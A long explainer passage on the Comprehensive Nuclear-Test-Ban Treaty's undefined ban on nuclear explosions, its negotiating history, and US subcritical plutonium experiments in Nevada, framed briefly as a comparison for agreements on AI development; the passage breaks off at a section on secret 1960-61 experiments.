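# Subcritical experiments and stockpile stewardship: permitted weapons research under nuclear test bans, and what it suggests for AI agreements

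## What counts as a nuclear test, and which tests are banned?

A nuclear test is a deliberate explosion in which a nuclear chain reaction supplies at least part of the energy. Eight countries have carried out more than 2,000 of them since 1945, mostly to develop weapons and prove that they work. Treaties have restricted such tests since 1963. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans them all, regardless of size or location, but it has never entered into force. Countries with nuclear weapons still study, repair and rebuild their warheads using methods that are supposed to stop short of a nuclear explosion, and they suspect one another of sometimes going further. An agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI models would face a related difficulty, because companies would still need to fix and test the models they already run.

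### Fission, criticality and yield

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and a few neutrons. If one neutron strikes another suitable nucleus, that nucleus may split too. Only a few materials can keep this process going. The reference site Nuclear Power lists uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239. Many neutrons cause no further fission, because they escape through the surface of the material or a nucleus absorbs them without splitting.

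Physicists describe a chain reaction using k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, the material is subcritical. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split and k is 0.9. The next generation has 900 fissions, the one after it 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in all (1,000 divided by 1 − 0.9). If k were 0.99, the total would be 100,000. A subcritical reaction therefore releases some nuclear energy, and more as k approaches 1, but the total is finite and, in these examples, very small.

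When k is exactly 1, the material is critical, and each generation has as many fissions as the last. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, calls this reaction self-sustaining, and it is how a power reactor runs at a steady output. When k is above 1, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows. A nuclear explosion needs this runaway growth. If k is 2, a thousand fissions become about a million within ten generations, and in a weapon each generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second.

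The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Very small yields can be expressed in grams of TNT, with one gram defined as one food calorie of energy.

Arguments over testing often use three terms for how warheads work. The primary is the fission stage, which goes off first. Its energy sets off the secondary, a separate stage that usually supplies most of a thermonuclear weapon's yield. Boosting uses a small quantity of fusion fuel to strengthen the primary's chain reaction.

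### From the 1963 treaty to the CTBT

Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru formally proposed a worldwide test ban in 1954, when the United States and the Soviet Union were exploding hydrogen bombs in the open air. The fallout set off protests in many countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a background report for the US Congress, those protests and the wish for better relations after the Cuban Missile Crisis led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

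President Kennedy had wanted to stop underground tests too, but according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium*, Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. (Kimball directs the association, which campaigns for the test ban.) Testing therefore moved underground, where 1,528 of the 2,056 tests in Kimball's tally took place. France and China never joined the 1963 treaty, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

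The next limit was loose. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 extended the cap to explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990. President Carter had set both aside to pursue a complete ban, but he pulled back when one seemed near, partly because of the argument, repeated in test ban debates ever since, that existing weapons would not stay reliable without continued tests.

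Governments stopped testing one by one, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union exploded its last device in October 1990 and declared a formal moratorium a year later, after a protest movement in Kazakhstan had forced the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site. Histories differ on whether the Soviet moratorium began in 1990 or 1991, probably because of the gap between the last test and the announcement. France paused in April 1992. The last American test, named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, and within two weeks President George H. W. Bush had signed a moratorium that Congress had passed despite his objections. Britain had been testing in Nevada and lost its test site when the Americans stopped. France resumed testing for a final series in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996, and China carried out its last announced test in July 1996.

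The American law prohibited US underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Under the law's terms, the prohibition has therefore lapsed, and American restraint has since depended on each president's policy. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. When Kimball reviewed the position a year later in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States had threatened to resume testing but had not done so.

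Diplomats negotiated the CTBT at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and India blocked the final text. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026). Two weeks later President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

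The core of the treaty is a sentence in Article I in which each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The wording comes from the 1963 treaty, without its list of environments. According to the American government's article-by-article analysis, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, negotiators left out the list because they thought it might suggest loopholes. They included "any other nuclear explosion" so that no party could justify a blast by calling it peaceful. For much of the negotiation, China wanted to keep peaceful explosions lawful. It gave way in exchange for a clause that lets a later review conference reopen the question, but only by consensus.

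### A treaty that is not in force

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, or formally consented to be bound. These states took part in the 1996 negotiating session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Most treaties need only a certain number of ratifications, but any one of the 44 can keep the CTBT from entering into force by not ratifying it.

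Support outside that group is close to universal but cannot bring the treaty into force. Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and CTBTO (2026), the factsheet of the treaty's organisation, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Of the 44 states whose ratification is required, 35 have ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification.

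The US Senate voted on the treaty once, on 13 October 1999, and rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. The short debate focused on whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them, using a then-unproven programme of inspection, experiment and computing, and whether an unfinished monitoring network would detect violations. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not ask the Senate to reconsider.

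Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 its lower house voted unanimously to revoke the ratification, and the speaker complained that the United States had left the treaty unratified for 23 years. The UN's formal notice, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), dates the withdrawal to 3 November 2023 and reproduces a letter from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, confirming that Russia remains a signatory and will keep taking part in the work of the treaty's organisation. Russia now has the same legal status as the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

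That position carries some obligations under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the agreement that governs how treaties work. The article, as quoted in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT.

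The rule's force is less certain than the treaty's supporters suggest. A signatory's duty lasts only until the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States arguably did that in 2018, although it has never withdrawn its signature. For states that have already ratified, the duty holds provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and the CTBT has still not entered into force after thirty years. The United States has also never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. The Arms Control Association says that every signatory must refrain from testing. Interfax's *Russia notifies UN of CTBT ratification withdrawal* (2023) also quotes Russia's foreign ministry as accepting all the rights and obligations of a signatory when the country gave up ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have no duty under Article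 18 because they never signed. India and Pakistan observe their own moratoria, while North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, the only undisputed tests by any country this century.

### The institutions and the three test sites

The body commonly called the CTBTO is formally the Preparatory Commission for an organisation that will exist only once the treaty is in force. It is based in Vienna and has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Its main job is to build and run the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network that detects explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive traces. More than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities already operate. The CTBTO cannot send inspectors until the treaty enters into force, so the nine missing ratifications also block the most direct way of settling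 a dispute about what happened at a test site.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's warheads through three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also runs the Nevada National Security Site, in the desert north-west of Las Vegas. The United States conducted 928 of its 1,054 nuclear tests in Nevada, including 100 in the atmosphere. The NNSA now uses the site for subcritical experiments, in which explosives shock plutonium or uranium but any chain reaction dies out.

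Russia's site is Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union detonated the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons, in 1961. It became Russia's only test site when Semipalatinsk closed and Kazakhstan became independent. China's site is Lop Nur, a dry salt-lake basin in the Xinjiang region, where it carried out its 45 announced tests. All three sites stayed open after announced testing ended, and because the treaty permits work there, a new tunnel or a busy road is not by itself proof of a violation.

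### What a ban on explosions leaves lawful

According to the government analysis of Article I, the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions, "not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy". The analysis gives examples of activities the United States considered lawful: computer modelling, pulsed reactors, laser fusion, research on explosives and fissile materials, and experiments that use explosives to drive weapon materials, including subcritical experiments. It also lists permitted work on the weapons themselves, which covers designing, developing, producing, remanufacturing and changing them, replacing their parts, and flight-testing components.

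Preparing for a banned test is allowed. During the negotiations, some delegations proposed prohibiting preparations, but others rejected the idea as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. The United States also objected because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. It still keeps that option open, with an official goal of being able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. Subcritical experiments can help make nuclear tests unnecessary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are also among the main activities that give the people needed for a test practice in the necessary skills.

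Other governments recognized this gap from the start. When Iran signed in 1996, it objected in an attached declaration that a ban on explosions limited the development of nuclear weapons only in certain respects and left other routes open. China concluded instead, in a declaration the same day, that it would have to ensure the "safety, reliability and effectiveness" of its own arsenal as long as large arsenals existed. The treaty's preamble describes the end of test explosions as a means of "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons", which is more than either government seems to have expected of the treaty, but Article I does not forbid governments to design them.

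## Why does the treaty ban every nuclear explosion without defining one?

The first paragraph of Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and obliges each party to prevent such explosions wherever it has jurisdiction or control. The second forbids each party to cause, encourage or take part in one anywhere else, so a government cannot pay a company to run a test on its behalf. Neither paragraph defines an explosion.

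Australia proposed the key phrase in March 1995, when at least four of the five recognised nuclear powers still wanted room for small nuclear explosions. By May 1996 four of the five had accepted the phrase as a ban on explosions of any size. China had also renounced thresholds but held out longer over peaceful explosions. The agreed meaning of the phrase had changed without any change to its wording, and governments have argued ever since about how firmly they are bound by that meaning.

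### Five ideas of a permissible explosion

The fullest account of the bargaining is Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva for British disarmament groups and later interviewed the American, Russian, Chinese and British ambassadors. She had also campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace. Her figures for what each power wanted in 1994 come from reports of private meetings, because the five powers never discussed them openly in the Conference on Disarmament.

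| Country | Limit it wanted (TNT equivalent) | Multiple of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg (about 4 lb) | 1 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | about 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tonnes | about 56,000–167,000 |
| China | perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a limit | about 280,000 |

The American figure, equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, came from a safety rule. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accident such as a bullet strike or a fall has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that amount. The Clinton administration had considered a limit of one kiloton in 1993 and dropped it. The administration described 1.8 kilograms as zero with a margin for error, and told the conference that it wanted a comprehensive ban with no threshold.

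Much of the argument concerned hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction grows briefly but releases very little energy. Britain and France also wanted an explicit right to test a weapon's safety "in exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one such test every five or ten years. The other three nuclear powers opposed this because nobody could verify that a country was not using a safety test to improve a design. India and Pakistan replied that a country with an unsafe weapon should get rid of it.

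Britain and France withdrew the idea on 6 April 1995, just before a conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the speech announcing this, the British ambassador, Michael Weston, also accepted the Australian wording, but said it should not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. Listeners took this as a reference to hydronuclear tests. So at that stage a government could endorse the wording that became Article I and still expect to carry out very small nuclear explosions.

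China refused to negotiate a numerical yield limit. It proposed banning any weapon test explosion that "releases nuclear energy", which would have ruled out even the American figure of 1.8 kilograms. It also proposed exempting peaceful explosions of any size.

### How the five arrived at zero

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent on 11 May 1995, and the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" on testing until a ban took effect. China tested a nuclear bomb four days later. In June President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight more French tests, and the US defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed that Washington was considering yield limits from zero to several hundred tons. The Pentagon favoured a limit of 500 tons.

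Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had explained that weapon designers could study fusion at yields of 100 to 200 tons and so partly check the performance of new boosted weapons, including new primaries. A 500-ton limit would therefore have let an important part of warhead development continue.

The US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked for advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that included former weapon designers. JASON's report, released on 4 August 1995, concluded that explosions below one kiloton would make the stockpile only slightly safer. The finding weakened the Pentagon's case, though Johnson doubts it settled the matter. O'Leary had expert advice on both sides, and Johnson thinks she chose mainly because she wanted a credible ban, then used the science to defend her choice. Johnson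 gives more weight to the public reaction against the French tests, which included boycotts of French wine and more than 35,000 messages to the White House and the Department of Energy.

France moved first, on 9 August, when a foreign ministry spokesman was asked on American radio whether the country's new position excluded hydronuclear tests and answered "zero". The French ambassador endorsed the Australian wording in Geneva the next day, and on 11 August President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". According to the Acronym Institute, the disarmament organisation that Johnson co-founded, Clinton had to choose between a real zero and a much higher limit because China would not accept four pounds as zero.

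Clinton attached six conditions, including funding a strong programme to maintain warheads, keeping the ability to resume testing, and being ready to leave the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of weapon. Britain depended on the Nevada site, so it had to follow the American position. In September Weston told the conference that the treaty should permit no test explosion with "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small".

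Russia was furious and took longer to accept a zero-yield ban. President Yeltsin stood smiling beside Clinton in October 1995 as Clinton announced that both supported one, but Russia did not confirm this in Geneva until 14 May 1996. Its ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, then stated that the treaty would ban nuclear explosions "without any 'thresholds'", listed conditions similar to Clinton's, and surprised his colleagues by saying that a ban without thresholds had always been Russia's view. In March, China had dropped its phrase about releasing nuclear energy, on the common understanding that the treaty would prohibit weapon test explosions "without any threshold".

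### Why the negotiators avoided a definition

Johnson writes that Britain, France, Russia and the United States at first all tried to keep a definition out of the treaty so that its ambiguity would cover the low-yield tests they wanted to continue. China, by contrast, asked for precise terms, partly because it feared that technically stronger rivals would exploit any loophole.

The official American explanation is that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists site records this as a decision made at the outset. Clinton sent that analysis to the Senate in 1997, a year after signing the treaty, as part of *Senate Treaty Document 105-28*. It is evidence of how the U.S. government read Article I, but other governments never agreed to it as a common interpretation.

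India's attempt at a definition in June 1995 shows the problems. Adapting a text by Cochran and Paine, India proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy from assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, by chemical explosives or other means. This would have covered hydronuclear tests and, on a plain reading, subcritical experiments. But it also risked banning laser fusion, which India itself wanted to develop.

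India later inserted "rapid" before "assembly", but this did not satisfy its critics. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), many delegations thought the definition would greatly complicate verification and still leave the status of civilian work unclear. Western nuclear powers complained that it would outlaw the use of nuclear weapons in war. The institute thought this objection applied equally to the Australian text. India offered to revise its draft and asked for suggestions, but Western delegations did not reply.

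Any physical definition would have run into similar problems, because a reactor, a laser fusion pellet, a subcritical experiment and a bomb all release nuclear energy. Defining an explosion by the amount of energy released would have reopened the dispute over thresholds. A definition based on the kind of chain reaction would have been clearer, and the United States later adopted one in its own policy, but the treaty does not include it.

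Attempts to list the permitted activities failed for more political reasons. The five nuclear-weapon states spent over a year trying to agree on a list, and the non-nuclear states unanimously opposed writing exceptions into the treaty. The United States instead drew up its own list, which it described as illustrative. It maintained that every negotiating party understood from Clinton's August 1995 speech that such work would continue. Other governments' objections in Geneva suggest that they did understand this, whether or not they accepted it.

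### What India and others objected to

In November 1995, while the treaty was still under negotiation, the US Department of Energy announced that it would begin subcritical experiments with plutonium the following June. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan at the conference. The announcement was so clumsy that some people in Washington suspected opponents in the weapon laboratories of trying to sabotage the treaty.

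Indonesia had already proposed to stop such work by removing the word "explosion" after "nuclear weapon test", so that the treaty would ban all weapon testing, including laboratory tests and computer simulation. It dropped the proposal in February 1996 and accepted the Australian text. Egypt, Iran, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria briefly revived the idea some months later because they were frustrated by the planned American experiments, but by then it had little chance of success. After the United States carried out a subcritical experiment in July 1997, Indonesia pointed out that it had withdrawn its proposal for the sake of consensus (Evans 2020, *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*).

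These proposals stemmed from a complaint about fairness. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the first year of talks, observed that technologically advanced countries tend to ban a weapon or activity for everyone once they can do without it themselves. Under a ban on explosions, countries with decades of test data, powerful computers and expensive laboratories could keep studying and refining warheads, while countries without them would have far fewer options.

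India made the argument most forcefully. Atal Behari Vajpayee, a member of parliament who soon became prime minister, told a UN committee in October 1995 that using innovative technology to develop or refine warheads would violate the spirit of a test ban. India wanted the preamble to make ending the improvement of nuclear weapons the treaty's principal objective. Britain, France and the United States refused to call this an objective, but they reluctantly allowed the text to describe constraints on weapon development as an effect of the ban, which is how the final preamble describes them.

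India also asked that the treaty take effect only once governments had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. The nuclear powers were certain to refuse, and India's non-aligned partners had expected it to ask for such language only in the preamble. Johnson concludes that India was preparing an excuse to reject the treaty and keep its option to test. American newspapers had already reported apparent preparations at the Indian test site, and India tested in 1998.

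India's argument may be sound whatever its motives. Evans, a legal scholar, agrees that subcritical experiments and simulation help governments extend the lives of their warheads and perhaps improve them, which limits what the treaty can do for disarmament. But he thinks critics go too far when they dismiss the treaty for this reason, because a government can't be fully confident that a new design will work without exploding one.

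### Do the nuclear powers share one standard?

The United States now has a precise criterion for what the treaty bans. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), a 2019 State Department report describes the treaty as banning any test that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". This reading allows experiments in which the reaction dies out but bans any in which it grows, however little energy is released.

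The other statements from 1995 and 1996 are worded differently. Britain's refers to any release of nuclear energy, which taken literally could rule out some subcritical experiments, although it still concerns only a "test explosion". Russia and China renounced thresholds, so no explosion is too small to count, but their statements do not specify when an experiment becomes an explosion.

American opponents of ratification cite the lack of a definition to argue that the nuclear powers never agreed on one. They worry that Russia might classify a tiny, contained release of energy as a laboratory experiment, carry it out, and still claim to observe a ban that has no threshold. About half the members of a congressional commission also opposed ratification, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2011) published an expanded version of their arguments.

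That worry had some basis even during the talks. Russia wanted to copy the 1963 treaty's list of environments and add "underground", and several Western delegations suspected that this might leave it unclear whether explosions inside a laboratory were banned. Russia denied intending this. It finally accepted the Australian text on the understanding that the wording was consistent with the 1963 treaty.

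The negotiating history is nevertheless fairly strong evidence against the critics. Russia had asked for an exemption for explosions of up to 10 tonnes, which made sense only if it expected the ban to cover them. It then resisted a zero limit for nine months after Clinton's announcement, which it would have had little reason to do if that limit had allowed its hydronuclear tests. France answered a direct question about hydronuclear tests. This evidence suggests that the five governments shared a political commitment to stop these tests, though it does not show that they all measure compliance in the same way.

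International law leads to a similar conclusion, though it does not settle exactly what counts as an explosion. Evans interprets Article I using the Vienna Convention's rules, starting with the ordinary meaning of "explosion" as a sudden, violent burst of energy. He concludes that the treaty bans any test of a completed nuclear device that ends in an explosion, whatever its size, but allows subcritical and computer tests. He adds that the lack of international protest against these tests supports his reading.

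A reaction with the energy of a few grams of TNT, however, is hardly a violent burst, so the case for banning it rests more on the negotiating history than on the dictionary definition of "explosion". The phrase "completed nuclear device" could also leave out a supercritical test of a partial assembly, even though the American standard forbids such a test.

Supporters of the treaty consider its zero-yield scope settled but still want governments to restate it. Kimball (2019), for example, writes that Article I covers all nuclear test explosions "no matter what the yield" and urges states to reaffirm their support for a zero-yield treaty. The five nuclear powers' 2016 joint statement does not settle the question, because the sentence that Arms Control Association writers quote from it reuses the treaty's undefined terms. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear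 Weapons Tests* describes how each of the three largest powers has been suspected of failing to hold its own moratorium to a zero-yield standard.

### Copying the undefined words into national law

Parties must also forbid their own citizens and companies to carry out nuclear explosions, normally by making it a crime. The CTBTO's *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2025) advises them to reproduce Article I in their criminal law, with penalties that reflect the seriousness of the crime. Some countries already allow life imprisonment for it.

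The guide lets each state decide whether it needs definitions. It offers model definitions but advises that any definition should match the terms' meaning under the treaty, so a legislator who wants to know exactly where an explosion begins must still rely on Article I. The guide also recommends criminalizing attempts and preparatory activities, although the treaty itself does not ban preparations for a test.

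The missing definition matters much more for a weapon laboratory whose lawful experiments stop just short of a supercritical reaction than in the trial of someone who had set off a bomb, where it would hardly matter. The government that interprets the rule for such a laboratory usually also owns it.

### Was silence worth it?

The treaty ended up strict in large part because the five nuclear powers failed to agree on details. Johnson believes they might have obtained a treaty with a low threshold if they had cooperated during the first half of the talks. In July 1994 many delegations would have tolerated hydronuclear tests in return for an early treaty, but a year later they would not. By then the five powers had no agreed yield limit to offer, and the short Australian phrase allowed them to accept a limit of zero without first settling every technical question.

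A list of permitted experiments would also have had drawbacks. It would have made each exception close to a treaty right and given other countries an official catalogue of ways to continue weapons research. The list would also have become outdated as laboratories developed new methods, and governments would have argued over whether an unlisted experiment was forbidden or had simply not been foreseen.

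Because the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, the zero-yield standard depends on speeches, national policies and memories of a negotiation that ended thirty years ago. A government can revise its interpretation far more easily than it can amend the treaty. A state that adopts a strict, public definition also limits its own laboratories without being able to cite an equally precise promise by its rivals.

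A definition would have solved only part of this problem. The most serious disputes are about what happened inside a closed tunnel, and better wording would not let anyone see inside. But a definition would have prevented a government from admitting to a very small supercritical test and calling it legal. The five could still close that gap without reopening the treaty by jointly stating that they adopt the American criterion.

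Such a statement is unlikely. In a briefing for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, suggested that the conference call on the nuclear powers to consult one another about activities at their former test sites. It also warned that American policy could make it hard for the conference even to reaffirm the importance of bringing the test ban into force.

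## What happens in a subcritical experiment, and how near is it to a forbidden test?

In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives squeeze plutonium much as they would in a warhead, but a chain reaction does not grow. It is over in a few microseconds. The United States runs its experiments at PULSE (the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation), nearly two miles of tunnels about 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert.

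PULSE began as a site for full nuclear tests. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, tells its history. Workers drilled the first shafts in 1968 for a test that scientists cancelled, and in 1990 a full test called Ledoux took place in a tunnel there. After the 1992 moratorium, Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer who had directed underground tests, suggested using the site for experiments without a nuclear explosion. He wanted to keep learning about the weapons and to preserve the ability to test.

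### One experiment from start to finish

An experiment usually enters the schedule five to ten years before it happens. A council from the three weapon laboratories and the Nevada site adjusts the schedule every six months, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. Each experiment needs a firm plan about three years ahead. Hundreds of people eventually work on it, including miners and pipefitters.

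Some of the preparation for subcritical experiments is done without plutonium. In a hydrodynamic experiment, explosives drive a substitute metal, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, so hard that it starts to flow like a liquid. Los Alamos planned three experiments with substitutes to prepare for a series of five subcritical ones starting in early 2026. Experiments with substitutes can show how the parts of a device move together, but they can't settle how plutonium behaves, which is what the designers are least sure of.

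The plutonium and the explosive go into a six-foot steel vessel, which crews lower down the shaft and take to a chamber called the "zero room". Next to it stands Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines that Los Alamos and its partners installed in 2003 for a single experiment and have used ever since. Space inside the vessel is tight. Chris Frankle, who coordinates the instruments, says in *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) that everybody wants a spot for their own probe and he has to choose. A typical experiment has about ten measuring systems and several hundred channels of data. The team connects and tests hundreds of fibres, aiming to time every signal to within a nanosecond.

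The test director runs a two-minute countdown from a control room. The explosive compresses the plutonium, and Cygnus sends X-rays through it. The images show how the metal moves, how its density changes and whether it collapses evenly. The first data arrive almost immediately. The crew then take the sealed vessel, with the plutonium still inside, to the end of a tunnel and encase it in concrete. Each of the earliest experiments used up an alcove, but the vessels keep the zero room clean enough to use again.

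The measurements go into the computer models that laboratories use to judge whether warheads would work. Those models rest on data from old nuclear tests, and GAO found that the models had become less certain because, with aging parts and design changes, the old data no longer fully describe the weapons in the stockpile. A model can be adjusted to fit an old test and still be wrong about a modified warhead. A new experiment lets designers check the model's prediction against a measured result.

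The people who praise these experiments most are often those who run them, and Gibson's articles come from one of the laboratories. But in 2016 JASON, the independent group of scientists that had advised on the test ban in 1995, reviewed the case for better experiments and agreed that the data had gaps.

### How many, and how often

The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report on the treaty, and only six more in the next ten years. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) reported that the 34th took place on 14 May 2024. The experiment recorded data on more than 200 channels and tested a new way of measuring momentum.

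It is unclear whether a 35th subcritical experiment has taken place. Officials at the Nevada site had scheduled one for April 2025, but the NNSA's acting head did not comment when a trade newsletter asked her that year whether it had happened (Exchange Monitor, *Trump*, 2025). In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service still counted 34. The NNSA's silence is at odds with American complaints that Russia and China disclose too little about their own test sites.

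The NNSA wants to conduct about three experiments a year by the end of the decade, five times the average rate between 2014 and 2024. NNSS, the organisation at the Nevada site, says the increase will provide more data and that there is no technical need to return to nuclear explosions. More experiments will also mean more activity at an old test site for foreign satellites to detect.

### Scorpius and Zeus

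Two new machines account for much of the planned growth. One of them, Scorpius, is a particle accelerator about 400 feet long. It will fire four pulses of electrons to take a series of X-ray images of the last part of an implosion, the stage that scientists understand least. Los Alamos expects to use it on full weapon assemblies. Engineers have to build it in pieces that fit into the mine's lift, in some places with less than an inch to spare.

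X-rays show where the plutonium is and how dense it has become, and Zeus will measure the chain reaction. A strong electrical pulse squeezes a hot gas of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, which gives off a burst of neutrons. Just as the explosive compresses the plutonium, the neutrons pass through it and split some of its nuclei. Those fissions emit gamma rays, which scientists can use to work out how readily one fission is leading to another. This should show how close the plutonium came to a self-sustaining reaction.

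The NNSA estimated in March 2023 that the machines and their tunnels would cost $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion. Scorpius accounts for $1.8 billion of that and its tunnels and utilities for another $610 million, which leaves roughly $100 million to $200 million for Zeus. Zeus was already two years late. GAO blamed the delay on weak coordination between the instrument's designers and the people preparing its space, who had to do extra mining when the design changed.

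These figures may now be too low. GAO reported in February 2026 that cost and schedule overruns across the NNSA's major projects had grown since 2023. Scorpius also seems to be slightly behind schedule. The 2023 plan was to complete it by fiscal year 2030, but Los Alamos said in October 2025 that it would be running in the early 2030s. Los Alamos expected Zeus within the next few years and planned to use it for four of the five experiments in the new series.

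### Where the line falls

Strictly speaking, subcritical experiments involve nuclear reactions and produce some nuclear yield, though brief descriptions often deny one or the other. Plutonium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and the neutrons they release can split others. Compressing the metal makes these further splits more likely, and Zeus will add neutrons on purpose.

A subcritical experiment has to keep k, the average number of new fissions per fission, below 1. A chain that starts with a single fission then adds up to

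1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total rises from 10 when k is 0.9 to 1,000 when k is 0.999. It has no finite value when k reaches 1, because the chain would go on for as long as the material stayed together. The American standard looks sharp because every chain ends by itself when k is below 1, while above 1 the reaction grows until something else stops it.

In an experiment, though, something else always stops the chain reaction soon. Suppose the plutonium stays compressed for one microsecond, long enough for about 100 generations of fission. (This is a simplification, since k changes throughout an implosion.) One initial fission would then produce about 63 in total if k were 0.99, 100 if it were exactly 1, and 170 if it were 1.01. The experiment at 0.99 would be legal and the one at 1.01 forbidden, yet the forbidden one would release less than three times as much nuclear energy,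 and both amounts would be tiny. The difference becomes large only at higher values of k. At 1.1, the total would be about 138,000.

A limit based on yield would be easier to picture, but no particular yield marks a change in the physics. The United States once wanted to allow yields of four pounds of TNT, or roughly two kilograms. Two kilograms of TNT releases about 8.4 million joules. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so it takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ fissions to match it. That many plutonium atoms weigh about a tenth of a milligram. The National Research Council's technical study *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives a similar figure of 0.12 milligrams, compared with the 1.2 kilograms of plutonium that fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb.

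Still, fissioning a tenth of a milligram is well past the zero-yield line. If k were 2, a chain starting with a single fission would need 58 generations to release as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, and only 23 more to reach the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

NNSA maintains that all 34 American experiments met the zero-yield standard. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the government is assessing its own work, and its staff do not always describe the limit carefully. The test director of the 2026 series told Gibson that Zeus would let scientists examine when plutonium achieves criticality. Taken literally, this means the experiment would reach the limit. He presumably meant that scientists would measure how close the plutonium gets to criticality, as Gibson's other article describes.

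An outsider would have trouble telling a subcritical experiment from a very small supercritical test. The National Research Council's committee thought that distant instruments would probably not detect such a test inside a suitable vessel, and that even persistent monitoring nearby might not distinguish the two. Neutron measurements like those planned for Zeus might eventually help a host country prove to visitors that an experiment stayed subcritical.

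### The secret experiments of 1960 and 1961

The United States deliberately worked on both sides of this line during an earlier halt to testing. It suspended nuclear tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union did the same after two more tests in November. Designers at Los Alamos used the pause to re-examine some puzzling results from recent tests of one-point safety, a weapon's protection against a nuclear explosion in an accident.

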